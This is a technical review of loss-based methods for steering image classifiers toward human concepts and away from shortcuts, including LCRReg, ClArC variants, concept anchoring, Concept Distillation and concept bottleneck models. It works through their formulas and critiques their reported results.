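Corbetta and colleagues also propose a loss based on a classifier's boundary. They describe it as a penalty on activations that lie close to the boundary, but the printed formula does something else. For one concept in one layer, it is

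loss = −|exp(−φ/c)|

where φ is the signed distance from the boundary and c sets how quickly the effect fades. With c = 1, the loss is −1 on the boundary and −0.14 at φ = 2. Training minimises the loss, so it would move that activation toward the boundary, and then past it, because the loss at φ = −2 is −7.39. If positive distances mean that the concept is present, the lowest losses lie far out on the side without it. The absolute value has no effect, since an exponential is always positive.

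Removing the leading minus sign from the printed expression gives exp(−|φ|/c), which would match the description. It equals 1 on the boundary and 0.14 at a distance of 2 on either side. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because networks trained with the boundary loss did better than networks trained without it. The corrected version still doesn't distinguish a concept's presence from its absence.

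### Does LCRReg remove shortcuts?

Corbetta and colleagues first tested the method on Elements, the synthetic dataset of small shapes. The network had to detect squares. All the squares in the training images had diagonal stripes, and the squares in the test images did not. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing between two classes scores 50%. LCRReg achieved higher balanced accuracy than ordinary training on this task, and also when the network had to detect two shapes, count squares, or tell several combinations of shapes apart. With the cosine loss, pattern-CAVs and regression concept vectors gave statistically significant gains. The boundary losses helped slightly less.

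The best settings used a large weight (α = 100) on the concept loss from the start of training, with directions computed once. At this weight, a cosine loss of 0.4 adds 40 to the total loss, whereas a classifier that guesses between two classes has a task loss of about 0.7. Gradually increasing the weight during training made no significant difference.

Training in separate stages did significantly worse. The network trained first on the task alone, then on the concept loss alone, and finally on the task again with the target layer and everything below it frozen. Corbetta and colleagues had hoped that separating the objectives would keep shortcuts out of the concept directions. One plausible reason for the failure is that a network trained on the cosine loss alone can reach zero loss by giving every image the same activation, anywhere on the concept direction, and so losing all information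 about the image. The last stage would have been unable to recover that information because the layers that lost it were frozen.

The medical experiments used photographs of the retina from the APTOS dataset, which the network had to classify as healthy or diseased. The concept was microaneurysms, and its directions were estimated from 128 pairs of images with and without pasted lesions. The classifier behind the CAV did little better than chance when each example took its lesions from a single source image, much better with five sources, and better still with ten.

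Corbetta and colleagues added artificial markers that correlated with the label in training, then swapped the markers between the classes at test time. When they tuned LCRReg's settings on validation images with the same markers as the training set, most of the benefit disappeared. This is to be expected, because a network that relies on the marker scores best on such images, so the tuning selects for it. When they instead reused the settings from the Elements dataset, the network became much more robust, with ordinary classifier-based CAVs doing best. LCRReg also beat networks that learned to predict the concept as a second task. But a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no marker-free images to tune on, and would have to trust that settings from another dataset carry over.

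The success of classifier-based CAVs is a little surprising, given Pahde and colleagues' evidence that pattern-CAVs are closer to a concept's actual effect on activations. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that directions that separate examples well make better training targets than directions that describe the concept well. That may be right for a loss that moves whole activation vectors, but the result could also be specific to the microaneurysm images. On Elements, pattern-CAVs gave the significant gain.

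Real differences between datasets were much harder to handle than artificial markers. Corbetta and colleagues trained on APTOS without added markers and tested on five outside collections of retinal photographs. The table gives the balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. PCBM-h is a concept bottleneck built on an already trained network, with a second classifier to capture information the concepts miss.

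| Method | APTOS | Average of five outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 57.17 |
| LCRReg | 94.7 | 58.31 |
| PCBM-h | 96.4 | 59.78 |
| LCRReg and PCBM-h | 95.2 | 61.18 |

The improvements from adding LCRReg are statistically significant across datasets, but small. A network with ordinary training scores almost 40 points lower on outside datasets than on APTOS, and LCRReg recovers about one of those points. On one outside dataset, LCRReg did slightly worse than ordinary training. PCBM-h alone did better than LCRReg alone, without changing the network's training, and using both did best. The drop of 2.1 points on APTOS is uncertain because scores varied by about that much between runs.

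The effect also varied between networks. For the results in the next table, every training image carried a marker. Each entry shows balanced accuracy with ordinary training and then with LCRReg.

| Network | Markers swapped | No markers | Markers as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.8 → 31.5 | 75.3 → 80.1 | 99.7 → 99.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.6 → 16.8 | 84.8 → 82.3 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7 → 65.7 | 88.9 → 85.3 | 99.1 → 93.8 |
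| Inception-v3 | 18.0 → 49.1 | 79.7 → 66.3 | 97.2 → 80.5 |

A score below 50% with swapped markers means that the network follows the marker more often than the disease. Three of the four networks still did so after LCRReg, which had minimal effect on ResNet-152. Inception-v3 gained 31 points with swapped markers but lost 13 on images with no markers, so it relied less on the shortcut but became worse at the task. No difference was statistically significant for any individual network. Corbetta and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet strong enough for larger architectures. ResNet-152 is much larger than the other three and may have more room to encode the marker in a way that satisfies the loss. However, this explanation is based on one network, and Inception-v3 gained more than the smaller ResNet-18.

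None of these scores measures interpretability. Apart from accuracy, the only evidence of what the trained networks use is saliency maps, which colour the pixels that seem to affect the output. In the examples shown, less colour fell on the markers. Corbetta and colleagues did not report whether the output had become more sensitive to microaneurysms, or whether changing the activation along that direction changed the diagnosis. The results are decent evidence that the loss can reduce some networks' reliance on a known shortcut, but they don't show whether those networks now rely on the sign that doctors look for instead.

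### Anchoring a concept at a chosen point

If a developer has even a few concept labels, the loss can distinguish the concept's presence from its absence. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) chooses a direction before training and pulls labelled examples toward it. The test used an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as an activation vector and then tries to reconstruct the input from that vector. The inputs were colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The activation vectors had four or five dimensions, and the network rescaled each to length one.

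The anchor for red was the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For examples labelled "red", the concept loss was

loss = 1 − z · v

where z is the rescaled activation. In two dimensions, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and has a loss of 0.4, the same as under LCRReg. But (−3, 4) becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and has a loss of 1.6. The minimum is at the anchor itself, and the opposite point is the worst possible place for a red example.

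Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels rare and unreliable to imitate those one might get for a large collection of web text. Pure red received the label only 8% of the time. An orange with full red and half green received it 0.8% of the time, and the probability fell quickly for other colours. About 83 of the 96,064 examples seen in training carried the label, or 0.09%. This percentage makes the method seem to rely less on labels than it did, because the training set contained only 512 distinct colours, which the network saw repeatedly. Pure red alone would have received the label about 15 times.

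A second term stopped the colours from crowding together. It raised the cosine between each pair of examples to the hundredth power and penalised the average. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing, so the term separates near-duplicates without disturbing the rest of the layout. In some runs, a further loss moved vivid colours into the plane of the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

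All 60 training runs with this design produced the intended layout. Fraser and Wielopolski tested two ways of using the known location of red to remove it. One of them, suppression, leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts an activation's component along the anchor each time the network runs. In the network they selected, suppression raised the reconstruction error for red from 0.00 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network returned a middle grey. The errors for lime, cyan, purple and the greys did not change measurably.

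Weight ablation permanently sets every weight into or out of the anchored dimension to zero. It raised the error for red by 0.33, but also for cyan by 0.34. The anchor loss had fixed the position of red without keeping other colours off the same axis, and cyan, the opposite of red, ended up at the negative end. Suppression probably spared cyan because, in its general form, it acts only on positive components.

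To delete red without damaging other colours, Fraser and Wielopolski added a fifth dimension and two losses on all examples. One loss pushed activations off the red axis, and the other pushed them away from its negative end. Strong repulsion cleared the axis early in training, and the anchor then pulled red back onto it. In the selected network, ablation now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other colours intact.

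They also deleted a concept that needs more than one direction. After confining vivid colours to two dimensions, they ablated both, and the network lost hue altogether but still reconstructed black, grey and white. This result is encouraging for deleting other concepts with a circular layout, such as the days of the week in language models.

These experiments test the output directly, unlike the saliency maps for LCRReg. If a dimension is removed and only red disappears, the network was using that dimension for red. But the main results come from the best of 60 runs. Fraser and Wielopolski scored selectivity by how closely the error after an intervention followed a colour's similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect fit. Suppression averaged 0.95 and varied little between runs. Ablation with the cleared axis averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so deletion was much less selective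 in some networks than in the one used for the main results.

Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed set of loss weights that worked, and they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching plots of the latent space. This is feasible with four dimensions and a known colour wheel, but nobody knows what the plot should look like for a concept like malice in a space with thousands of dimensions. Larger networks also have connections that skip layers, which might let information about a concept bypass the anchor. If many concepts are anchored, they could compete for space.

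Deletion may also leave traces. The network rescales each activation vector to length one, but a vector that has lost its main component might be unusually short before rescaling. Someone who inspected these lengths might be able to tell which inputs the developer had tried to make the network forget. Fraser and Wielopolski raised this possibility but did not test whether it would help an attacker restore the concept.

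### Matching human judgements of similarity

A loss can also bring latent space closer to human concepts without specifying any. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses data from people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. It fits a linear transformation to a large image network so that the network's similarities reproduce these choices, including how unsure people were. The paper then trains other "student" networks to match this "teacher" on new triplets of photographs. Suppose the teacher's similarities are 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and fish, and 1 for wolf and fish. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives dog and wolf a 58% probability of being the closest pair and each other pair 21%. The loss is the divergence between these probabilities and the student's, plus a penalty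 for moving the student's weights far from their original values.

On triplets from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority human choice 36 to 57% of the time. After training, agreement rose to 66 to 69%, higher than the 62% agreement between one person and the majority of the others. Lizards, which one network had placed near plants of similar colour and texture, moved closer to other animals. Accuracy on other tasks mostly improved too. When classifying images from one labelled example per class, the networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons, and all of them improved on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Some of this gain may come from learning from a strong teacher network rather than from the human judgements.

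The training organizes latent space more as humans would, but it does not assign "animal" to a direction, so a developer who wants to inspect or remove that concept still has to find it. Human judgements are also an imperfect target. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that these judgements vary between people and cultures and contain contradictions. They also note that their model ignores context, although whether a lizard belongs with a fish or a leaf can depend on why someone is asking.

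## How does a loss change the output's dependence on a concept?

Moving activations toward a concept direction does not determine whether the output depends on the concept, because the later layers also affect this. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier computes its melanoma score as 3a1 + a2, where a1 measures a timestamp printed on the photograph and a2 measures a feature of the lesion. A second classifier has the same activations, but its score is a2 alone. Both give the timestamp its own axis, so a loss on the activations would be equally low for both, even though only the first classifier's score depends on the timestamp.

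A developer could correct the first classifier either by making a1 the same for every image, so that later layers can't use it to tell images apart, or by training the weight of 3 down to zero.

### Adding or removing an artefact

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the activations uniform. Its projective version, P-ClArC, replaces each activation vector a with

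a − v(v · (a − z))

where v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length one, and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. Let v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2). An image with a timestamp at (5, 3) moves to (1, 3), and its melanoma score falls from 18 to 6. Every image now has a1 = 1, so the timestamp can no longer help to separate the classes. The weights stay as they were, and the network may need no further training.

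The augmentative version, A-ClArC, instead gives every image the artefact's average activation, say a1 = 5, during fine-tuning. The melanoma scores are too high at first, and the task loss trains the later layers to correct them. In this example, those layers could do so by subtracting a constant, without changing the weight of 3. More generally, Dreyer and colleagues point out that ClArC reduces the dependence only indirectly, so part of it may remain.

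P-ClArC also assumes that nothing useful lies along v. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a horse classifier that relies on hurdles. The hurdle direction overlaps with the direction for stripes, so removing it may make horses harder to tell from zebras. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' tests, P-ClArC cut an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, though it did little harm in most of their other tests.

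Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a class associated with the artefact or when a detector finds the artefact in the image. The network can then still use stripes to recognise a zebra. They report that this does less damage on skin photographs and synthetic birds while keeping reliance on the artefacts low. But if the detector misses an artefact, the network runs uncorrected. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the CAVs so that the directions for different concepts overlap less. With an adjusted CAV, P-ClArC let a VGG-16 that had learned a timestamp shortcut perform well on images with and without the timestamp.

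### Penalising sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues' own method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), trains the later layers to stop responding to the artefact. It fine-tunes the network with the penalty

L = (∇f · v)²

where f is the output as a function of the activations. For a small step ε along v,

f(a + εv) = f(a) + ε(∇f · v) + terms in ε² and higher

If ∇f · v is zero, the middle term vanishes, and halving the step cuts the change in the output to about a quarter or less. The output is then "locally insensitive", which means only that very small steps hardly change it.

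In the melanoma example, the gradient is (3, 1). Because the score is linear, the penalty is the square of the timestamp's weight, which is 9. Gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a step size of 0.1, moves that weight from 3 to 2.4, then to 1.92, and on toward zero. If the timestamp predicts the label in the training data, the task loss pushes the weight back up, and λ determines where it settles.

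RR-ClArC freezes the layer with the CAV and all layers below it, so a monitor that reads the timestamp from this layer would give the same result before and after the correction.

A classifier with several classes has several outputs, and the penalty becomes

L = (∇(m₁f₁ + … + mₖfₖ) · v)²

where the developer chooses the numbers m₁, …, mₖ. Setting them all to one can fail. If the timestamp has a sensitivity of 3 for "melanoma" and −3 for "mole", the two cancel and the penalty is zero, although both outputs depend on the timestamp. Dreyer and colleagues instead choose each m at random as 1 or −1 for every image. The penalty is then 0 half the time and 36 the other half, an average of 18, or 3² + (−3)². In general the average is the sum of the squared sensitivities, so nothing cancels in the long run. Random signs worked slightly better in their tests.

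The developer can also correct a single class by setting its m to one and the others to zero. Dreyer and colleagues did this for ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish, half of which carried a timestamp in training. Other classes, such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", legitimately respond to printed digits. In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on the 20 classes that reacted most to the timestamp. RR-ClArC preserved it when it corrected tench alone, but not when it corrected all classes. With the single-class correction, the timestamp can still lower the probability of "tench" by raising the logit for "digital clock", even if the tench logit ignores the timestamp.

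### Accuracy with and without the artefact

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the output's sensitivity to pixels instead of activations. RRR needs a mask that marks the irrelevant pixels in each image.

Three of the datasets had an artefact added to some images of one class, which gave the networks a shortcut: hidden text in 8 to 12.5% of the melanomas, extra brightness in 20% of the X-rays from one age bracket, and a timestamp on the tench. The fourth, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to recognise blonde hair. It already contained a shortcut. People with collars were mostly dark-haired men in suits, so the networks treated a collar as evidence against blonde hair.

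Each table entry gives the accuracy in percent on clean test images, then on biased ones. The biased images all had the artefact, whatever their class. For CelebA, they were the test photographs with collars.

| Dataset and network | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
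| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Bone age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
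| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC scored higher than RRR on biased images in every row. Its lead was largest on the X-rays, where the artefact covers the whole image. RRR's mask therefore marks every pixel as irrelevant, including the bones, and gives the method little useful information. On CelebA, where the artefact is a collar and easy to mask, the two methods differed by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

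Dreyer and colleagues say that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images. That holds for ImageNet but seems generous for the skin photographs, where EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points of accuracy with a standard error of less than one point. They expect some loss when the artefact's direction overlaps with useful features. Increasing λ raised accuracy on biased images up to a point, then lowered it. RR-ClArC added about 20% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for RRR.

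### Concept Distillation

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, developed a similar loss that can also increase a network's sensitivity to a concept. It is the absolute cosine of the angle between the concept direction and the gradient of the task loss:

L = |cos(∇L₀, v)|

Subtracting this from one gives a loss that encourages sensitivity. Because of the absolute value, neither version distinguishes a concept that counts toward a class from one that counts against it. This is fine for a shortcut, which shouldn't affect the class either way, but a developer who wants microaneurysms to count toward disease has to rely on the task loss to get the sign right. Gupta and colleagues only reduced sensitivity in their classification experiments.

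The cosine measures the concept's influence relative to everything else. With v = (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, and RR-ClArC's penalty would be 9. If the second component grows to 40, the cosine falls to 0.07, but the penalty stays at 9 because the output is still as sensitive to the concept. Shrinking the whole gradient to (0.3, 0.4) instead cuts the penalty to 0.09 and leaves the cosine at 0.6. A network can do this by scaling down all its logits, which doesn't change its predictions. The task loss limits this because it is lower when correct answers are more confident.

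Gupta and colleagues also wanted to apply the loss within intermediate layers, where no correct answer is available. They therefore group each class's activations into K clusters and use the cluster centres P₁, …, P_K as a prototype of the class. In place of the task loss they put the average squared distance to these centres:

L_p = (1/K) Σ ‖a − Pₖ‖²

The gradient of the prototype loss with respect to the activations a is 2(a − P̄), where P̄ is the average of the centres. If Gupta and colleagues differentiate with respect to the same layer's activations, as the printed formulas suggest, the output no longer appears in the concept loss. The concept loss is lowest when images of a class don't differ from the class average along the concept direction. If all zeros are red and all ones are green, colour could separate the two classes completely without raising this loss. The prototype version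 may therefore work more like a loss on activations than a loss on the output's dependence on the concept, which makes its benefits harder to explain.

The concept directions come from a teacher network, because a biased network may not represent the concept separately from the class. The teacher is DINO, a vision transformer trained on many unlabelled images. A small network translates DINO's activations into the student's latent space, where a linear classifier finds the CAV using 50 to 150 concept images.

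Three of the datasets contained handwritten digits whose colour, texture or accompanying grey patch indicated the digit in training but not in testing. In the fourth, BFFHQ, the task was to recognise gender. Its training images showed young women and old men, and its test images showed old women and young men. The last column adds RRR's loss on the pixels, which Gupta and colleagues call a local loss.

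| Dataset | Shortcut | No correction | Without teacher | With teacher | With teacher and local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 0.1 | 26.97 | 41.83 | 50.93 |
| TextureMNIST | Texture | 11.23 | 38.72 | 48.82 | 56.57 |
| DecoyMNIST | Grey patch | 52.84 | 87.49 | 98.58 | 98.98 |
| BFFHQ | Age | 56.87 | 59.4 | 63 | not given |

These are large gains on coloured and textured digits, where RRR alone achieved almost nothing. But a network that ignored colour and recognised shapes well should classify nearly all the digits correctly, as the corrected networks did on DecoyMNIST. With the local loss, the network corrected for colour scored only 46.62% even on randomly coloured digits, so it either still used colour or had not learned the shapes properly. On BFFHQ, another debiasing method scored 61.27%, varying by about 3 points between runs, so the lead there is not convincing.

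A separate table gives the ColorMNIST results by component: 9.96% with neither teacher nor prototypes, 26.97% with prototypes alone, 30.94% with the teacher alone, and 50.93% with both. The table doesn't list the local loss, but in the main comparison 50.93% is the result with that loss included. The teacher and prototypes without it scored 41.83%. Adding prototypes to the teacher may therefore raise the score by about 11 points rather than 20.

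The method also depends on the teacher being less biased than the student. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with teachers that had the student's architecture and trained them on data with different shares of colour-biased images. The student scored 40.47% when 5% of the teacher's images were biased, 33.18% at 10%, 30.38% at 25% and 28.74% at 75%. At 90% it scored 23.23%, worse than with no teacher. Most of the benefit disappeared by 25%, so a developer would need good reason to believe the teacher doesn't share the shortcut.

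### Reading TCAV scores after training

Gupta and colleagues also report that TCAV scores for the shortcuts fell from 0.78 to 0.13 for age, 0.52 to 0.21 for colour, 0.68 to 0.43 for texture and 0.57 to 0.45 for grey patches. They interpret this as lower sensitivity. But the score is only the fraction of inputs with a positive sensitivity, so a score of 0.13 for age means 87% of the sensitivities were negative or zero. The score would be the same whether age now influenced the output strongly in the opposite direction, or the sensitivities were tiny and mostly negative, or they were exactly zero for many images.

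A network that is almost insensitive to a concept would normally have tiny positive and negative sensitivities in about equal numbers, giving a score near 0.5. The scores for texture and grey patches moved closer to 0.5, while those for age and colour moved further from it. The colour score was misleading even before the correction. It was 0.52, which suggested almost no dependence on colour, but the network got nearly every digit wrong when the colours changed. This may be because the concept set compared coloured patches with random shapes, so the CAV may have represented the presence of any colour, whereas the shortcut depended on the specific colour.

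The average absolute sensitivity is a better measure than the TCAV score because it accounts for the size of the sensitivity. Dreyer and colleagues report both, and the two can give conflicting results. In ResNet-18 on skin photographs, RR-ClArC cut the average size from 8.19 to 0.11 (in thousandths), but the TCAV score only fell from 1.00 to 0.76. In EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, RRR had a seemingly ideal TCAV score of 0.50, but the average size only fell from 1.47 to 1.09. RR-ClArC's score in that model was further from the ideal, at 0.43, but its average size rounded to zero.

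Even a good measure of sensitivity can exaggerate the benefit of a loss that optimises something similar. Gupta and colleagues also applied their loss to a network that separates a photograph into surface colour and shading. A score based on concept sensitivity, which measures how well the surface colours stay the same when the lighting changes, rose from 5.4 to 78.5 on real-world concept images. The average squared error of the surface colours fell only from 0.066 to 0.059.

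### Large changes and other directions

The gradient measures the effect of a very small change in the activations, but adding a timestamp changes them by a large amount. Suppose a score is 0 until a1 reaches 3, rises steeply to 10 at a1 = 4, and stays there. Images without the timestamp have a1 = 1 and images with it have a1 = 6. The gradient is zero at every training image, so RR-ClArC's penalty is also zero, even though the timestamp raises the score by 10.

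Something like this may have happened in VGG-16 on the skin photographs. RR-ClArC reduced the network's average sensitivity to the hidden text by 97%, but adding the text to every image still lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with 41 before the correction. The network became much more robust, but much less so than the drop in sensitivity suggests.

An inaccurate concept direction could also explain the gap. An artefact may not change every image's activations in the same way. For example, if white timestamps raise a1 by one, black ones raise a2 by one, and both are equally common, the average change points along (1, 1). The output a1 − a2 is not sensitive to that direction, although white timestamps raise it and black ones lower it. Bareeva and colleagues added light reflections to skin photographs and found a cosine of 0.47 between the actual change in a ResNet-18's activations and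 a pattern-CAV estimated from the original dataset. At that angle, an output that is not sensitive to the CAV can still be sensitive to the direction of the actual change, by up to 88% of its gradient's length. The CAV may also represent a different feature, since *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that classifier-based CAVs often classify the concept very accurately while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with it.

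The CelebA results suggest that other directions carry some of the information. In EfficientNet-B0, the average sensitivity to the collar's direction fell to almost zero, and accuracy on photographs with collars rose by 19 points. But according to an attribution method, the collar's share of the prediction fell only from 26% to 21%. In VGG-16, that share fell from 14% to 2%.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) avoids both problems by comparing real changes. The developer supplies pairs of inputs that differ only in the unwanted attribute, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp. For each input, the method multiplies every feature in the last layer by its classifier weight for each class to get the feature's contribution to that class, then penalises differences in these contributions within each pair. In the example with two colours of timestamp, adding a white one changes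 the first feature's contribution by one, so the penalty is no longer zero. Such pairs are easy to make for a timestamp but much harder to make for a person's age, because almost any edit changes other things too.

### Correction with scarce data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested RR-ClArC independently under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and a very strong shortcut. In CelebA, for instance, the task was to recognise smiles, and 98% of the smiling faces carried a bold watermark while 98% of the others carried a faint one. Each group that contradicted the shortcut had eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, then averaged the results so that rare combinations counted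 as much as common ones.

Over the nine tests, this measure averages 64.7% before correction, 75.2% with P-ClArC and 78.9% with RR-ClArC. Group DRO, a standard method that gives more weight to groups with high losses, averages 71.3%. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) has the highest average, at 84.1%. It alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too, and trains on the cases where it hasn't. CFKD had some advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

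RR-ClArC did not always improve accuracy. On tissue images from two hospitals whose slides have different tints, it raised accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3% when each tint went with one class. When only the cancer images were unbalanced, accuracy barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.1%, while P-ClArC and Group DRO both reached about 81%.

Delzer and Bender also found RR-ClArC hard to tune. Small changes in its settings could drastically alter accuracy, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. Fine-tuning sometimes took more than 200 passes through the data, compared with the ten that Dreyer and colleagues used. When a group has only two validation images, a poor setting can also look good by luck.

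These results depend on labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels inferred from clusters of similar heatmaps, and found usable clusters in only five of the nine cases. With the inferred labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On images of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. For the smiling faces, the concept direction was good enough, since one of the 20 settings that looked best in validation performed about as well as the best setting with true labels. But a worse setting scored higher on the mislabelled validation images.

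*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for the direction without such labels. It breaks a class's activations down into a small set of concepts, takes one gradient step on the activations, and compares how strongly each concept is present before and after. In a network that classified birds partly by their background, the breakdown reliably contained a concept dominated by the background when it had at least ten concepts and used image patches of a suitable size. On coloured digits, networks trained without the bias produced no such direction. A developer could in principle pass a direction found this way to RR-ClArC, but would still need some labelled images to choose the settings and check that the correction had worked.

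## What does it cost in accuracy to predict through concepts?

After the corrections described so far, a network can still use information other than the concepts to reach its answer. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by passing only its concept predictions to the part that chooses the label. If the concepts leave out something the task needs, the model can't use it, so accuracy is most likely to drop with this design.

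### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into a function g, which predicts k concepts from the input x, and a function f, which predicts the label from those k predictions. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train with

total loss = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

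where y is the true label and cⱼ is the true value of concept j. For a yes-or-no concept such as "black wings", the concept loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69.

Joint training minimises the whole sum at once. Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels, then freezes g and trains f on g's predictions. Independent training also fits g to the concept labels but trains f on the true concepts, so f receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.

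Suppose g often mistakes straight beaks for curved ones. Under sequential training, f learns to give the beak prediction little weight. Under independent training, f gives it full weight, which causes mistakes until someone corrects the prediction by hand. Koh and colleagues saw this trade-off on knee X-rays. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but did best when all ten of its concept predictions were replaced with the true values.

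The X-ray task was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other task was to identify bird species in photographs from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table gives the root mean square error for the X-ray task (lower is better) and the percentage accuracy for the bird task.

| Model | Knee error | Bird species | Bird concepts |
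|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0 | 96.6 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7 | 96.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| Same network, no concept loss | 0.441 | 82.5 | 90.7 (probe) |
| Free network with concept loss | 0.425 | 83.8 | not given |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task and may have improved it. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other schemes. Accuracy fell only when the narrow layer's 112 units had to represent the chosen concepts. A network with the same layer but no concept loss scored almost the same as a network without the layer, which scored 82.7%.

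### Where the cost comes from

The simplest cause of lost accuracy is an incomplete concept set. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used eight yes-or-no attributes to sort CelebA's celebrity photographs into 256 classes, but gave the models labels for only six of the attributes. Even a model that knew those six perfectly would have four classes left to choose from. If the other two attributes were independent coin flips, a model that knew only those six could get at most 25% right.

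Noisy concept labels are harder to diagnose. In CUB, a single crowd worker marked the concepts in each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows were marked as showing black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the voted labels match the workers' own for only 82% of image-concept pairs, and for 84% where the workers were surest. In some mismatches the worker had made a mistake. In others, a feature such as the wing was out of sight, or the bird's plumage was unusual for its species.

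A network that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score near 82% on the voted labels, perhaps a little higher because some of the disagreements are the workers' errors. The bottleneck models above scored about 97%. To reach that score, they must partly recognise the species and infer the concepts from it, which reverses the intended order of prediction.

The labels also affect task accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues' joint bottleneck predicted species with 72.6% accuracy after training on voted labels and 58.2% after training on the individual workers' labels. Voting removes noise, but it also gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra information these labels give about the species.

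To estimate how much the concepts reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict it from the workers' labels alone, without the image. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time. A bottleneck model could exceed this because it might detect how curved a beak is, while the label records only "curved". But bottleneck models are about twice as accurate, and this extra detail seems unlikely to account for all of the difference.

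Conflicting gradients are a third cause, and they arise only in joint training. Suppose the concept label asks for a score of 1 on some photograph, while the species prediction would be best with a score of 3. If both losses are squared distances, training settles at

s = (3 + λ) / (1 + λ)

This is 2.98 at λ = 0.01, 2 at λ = 1 and 1.02 at λ = 100. A developer can choose which objective to favor, but no λ satisfies both. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the knees. At λ = 0.01 on the knees, the concept units matched their concepts so poorly that replacing their predictions with the true values slightly increased the error.

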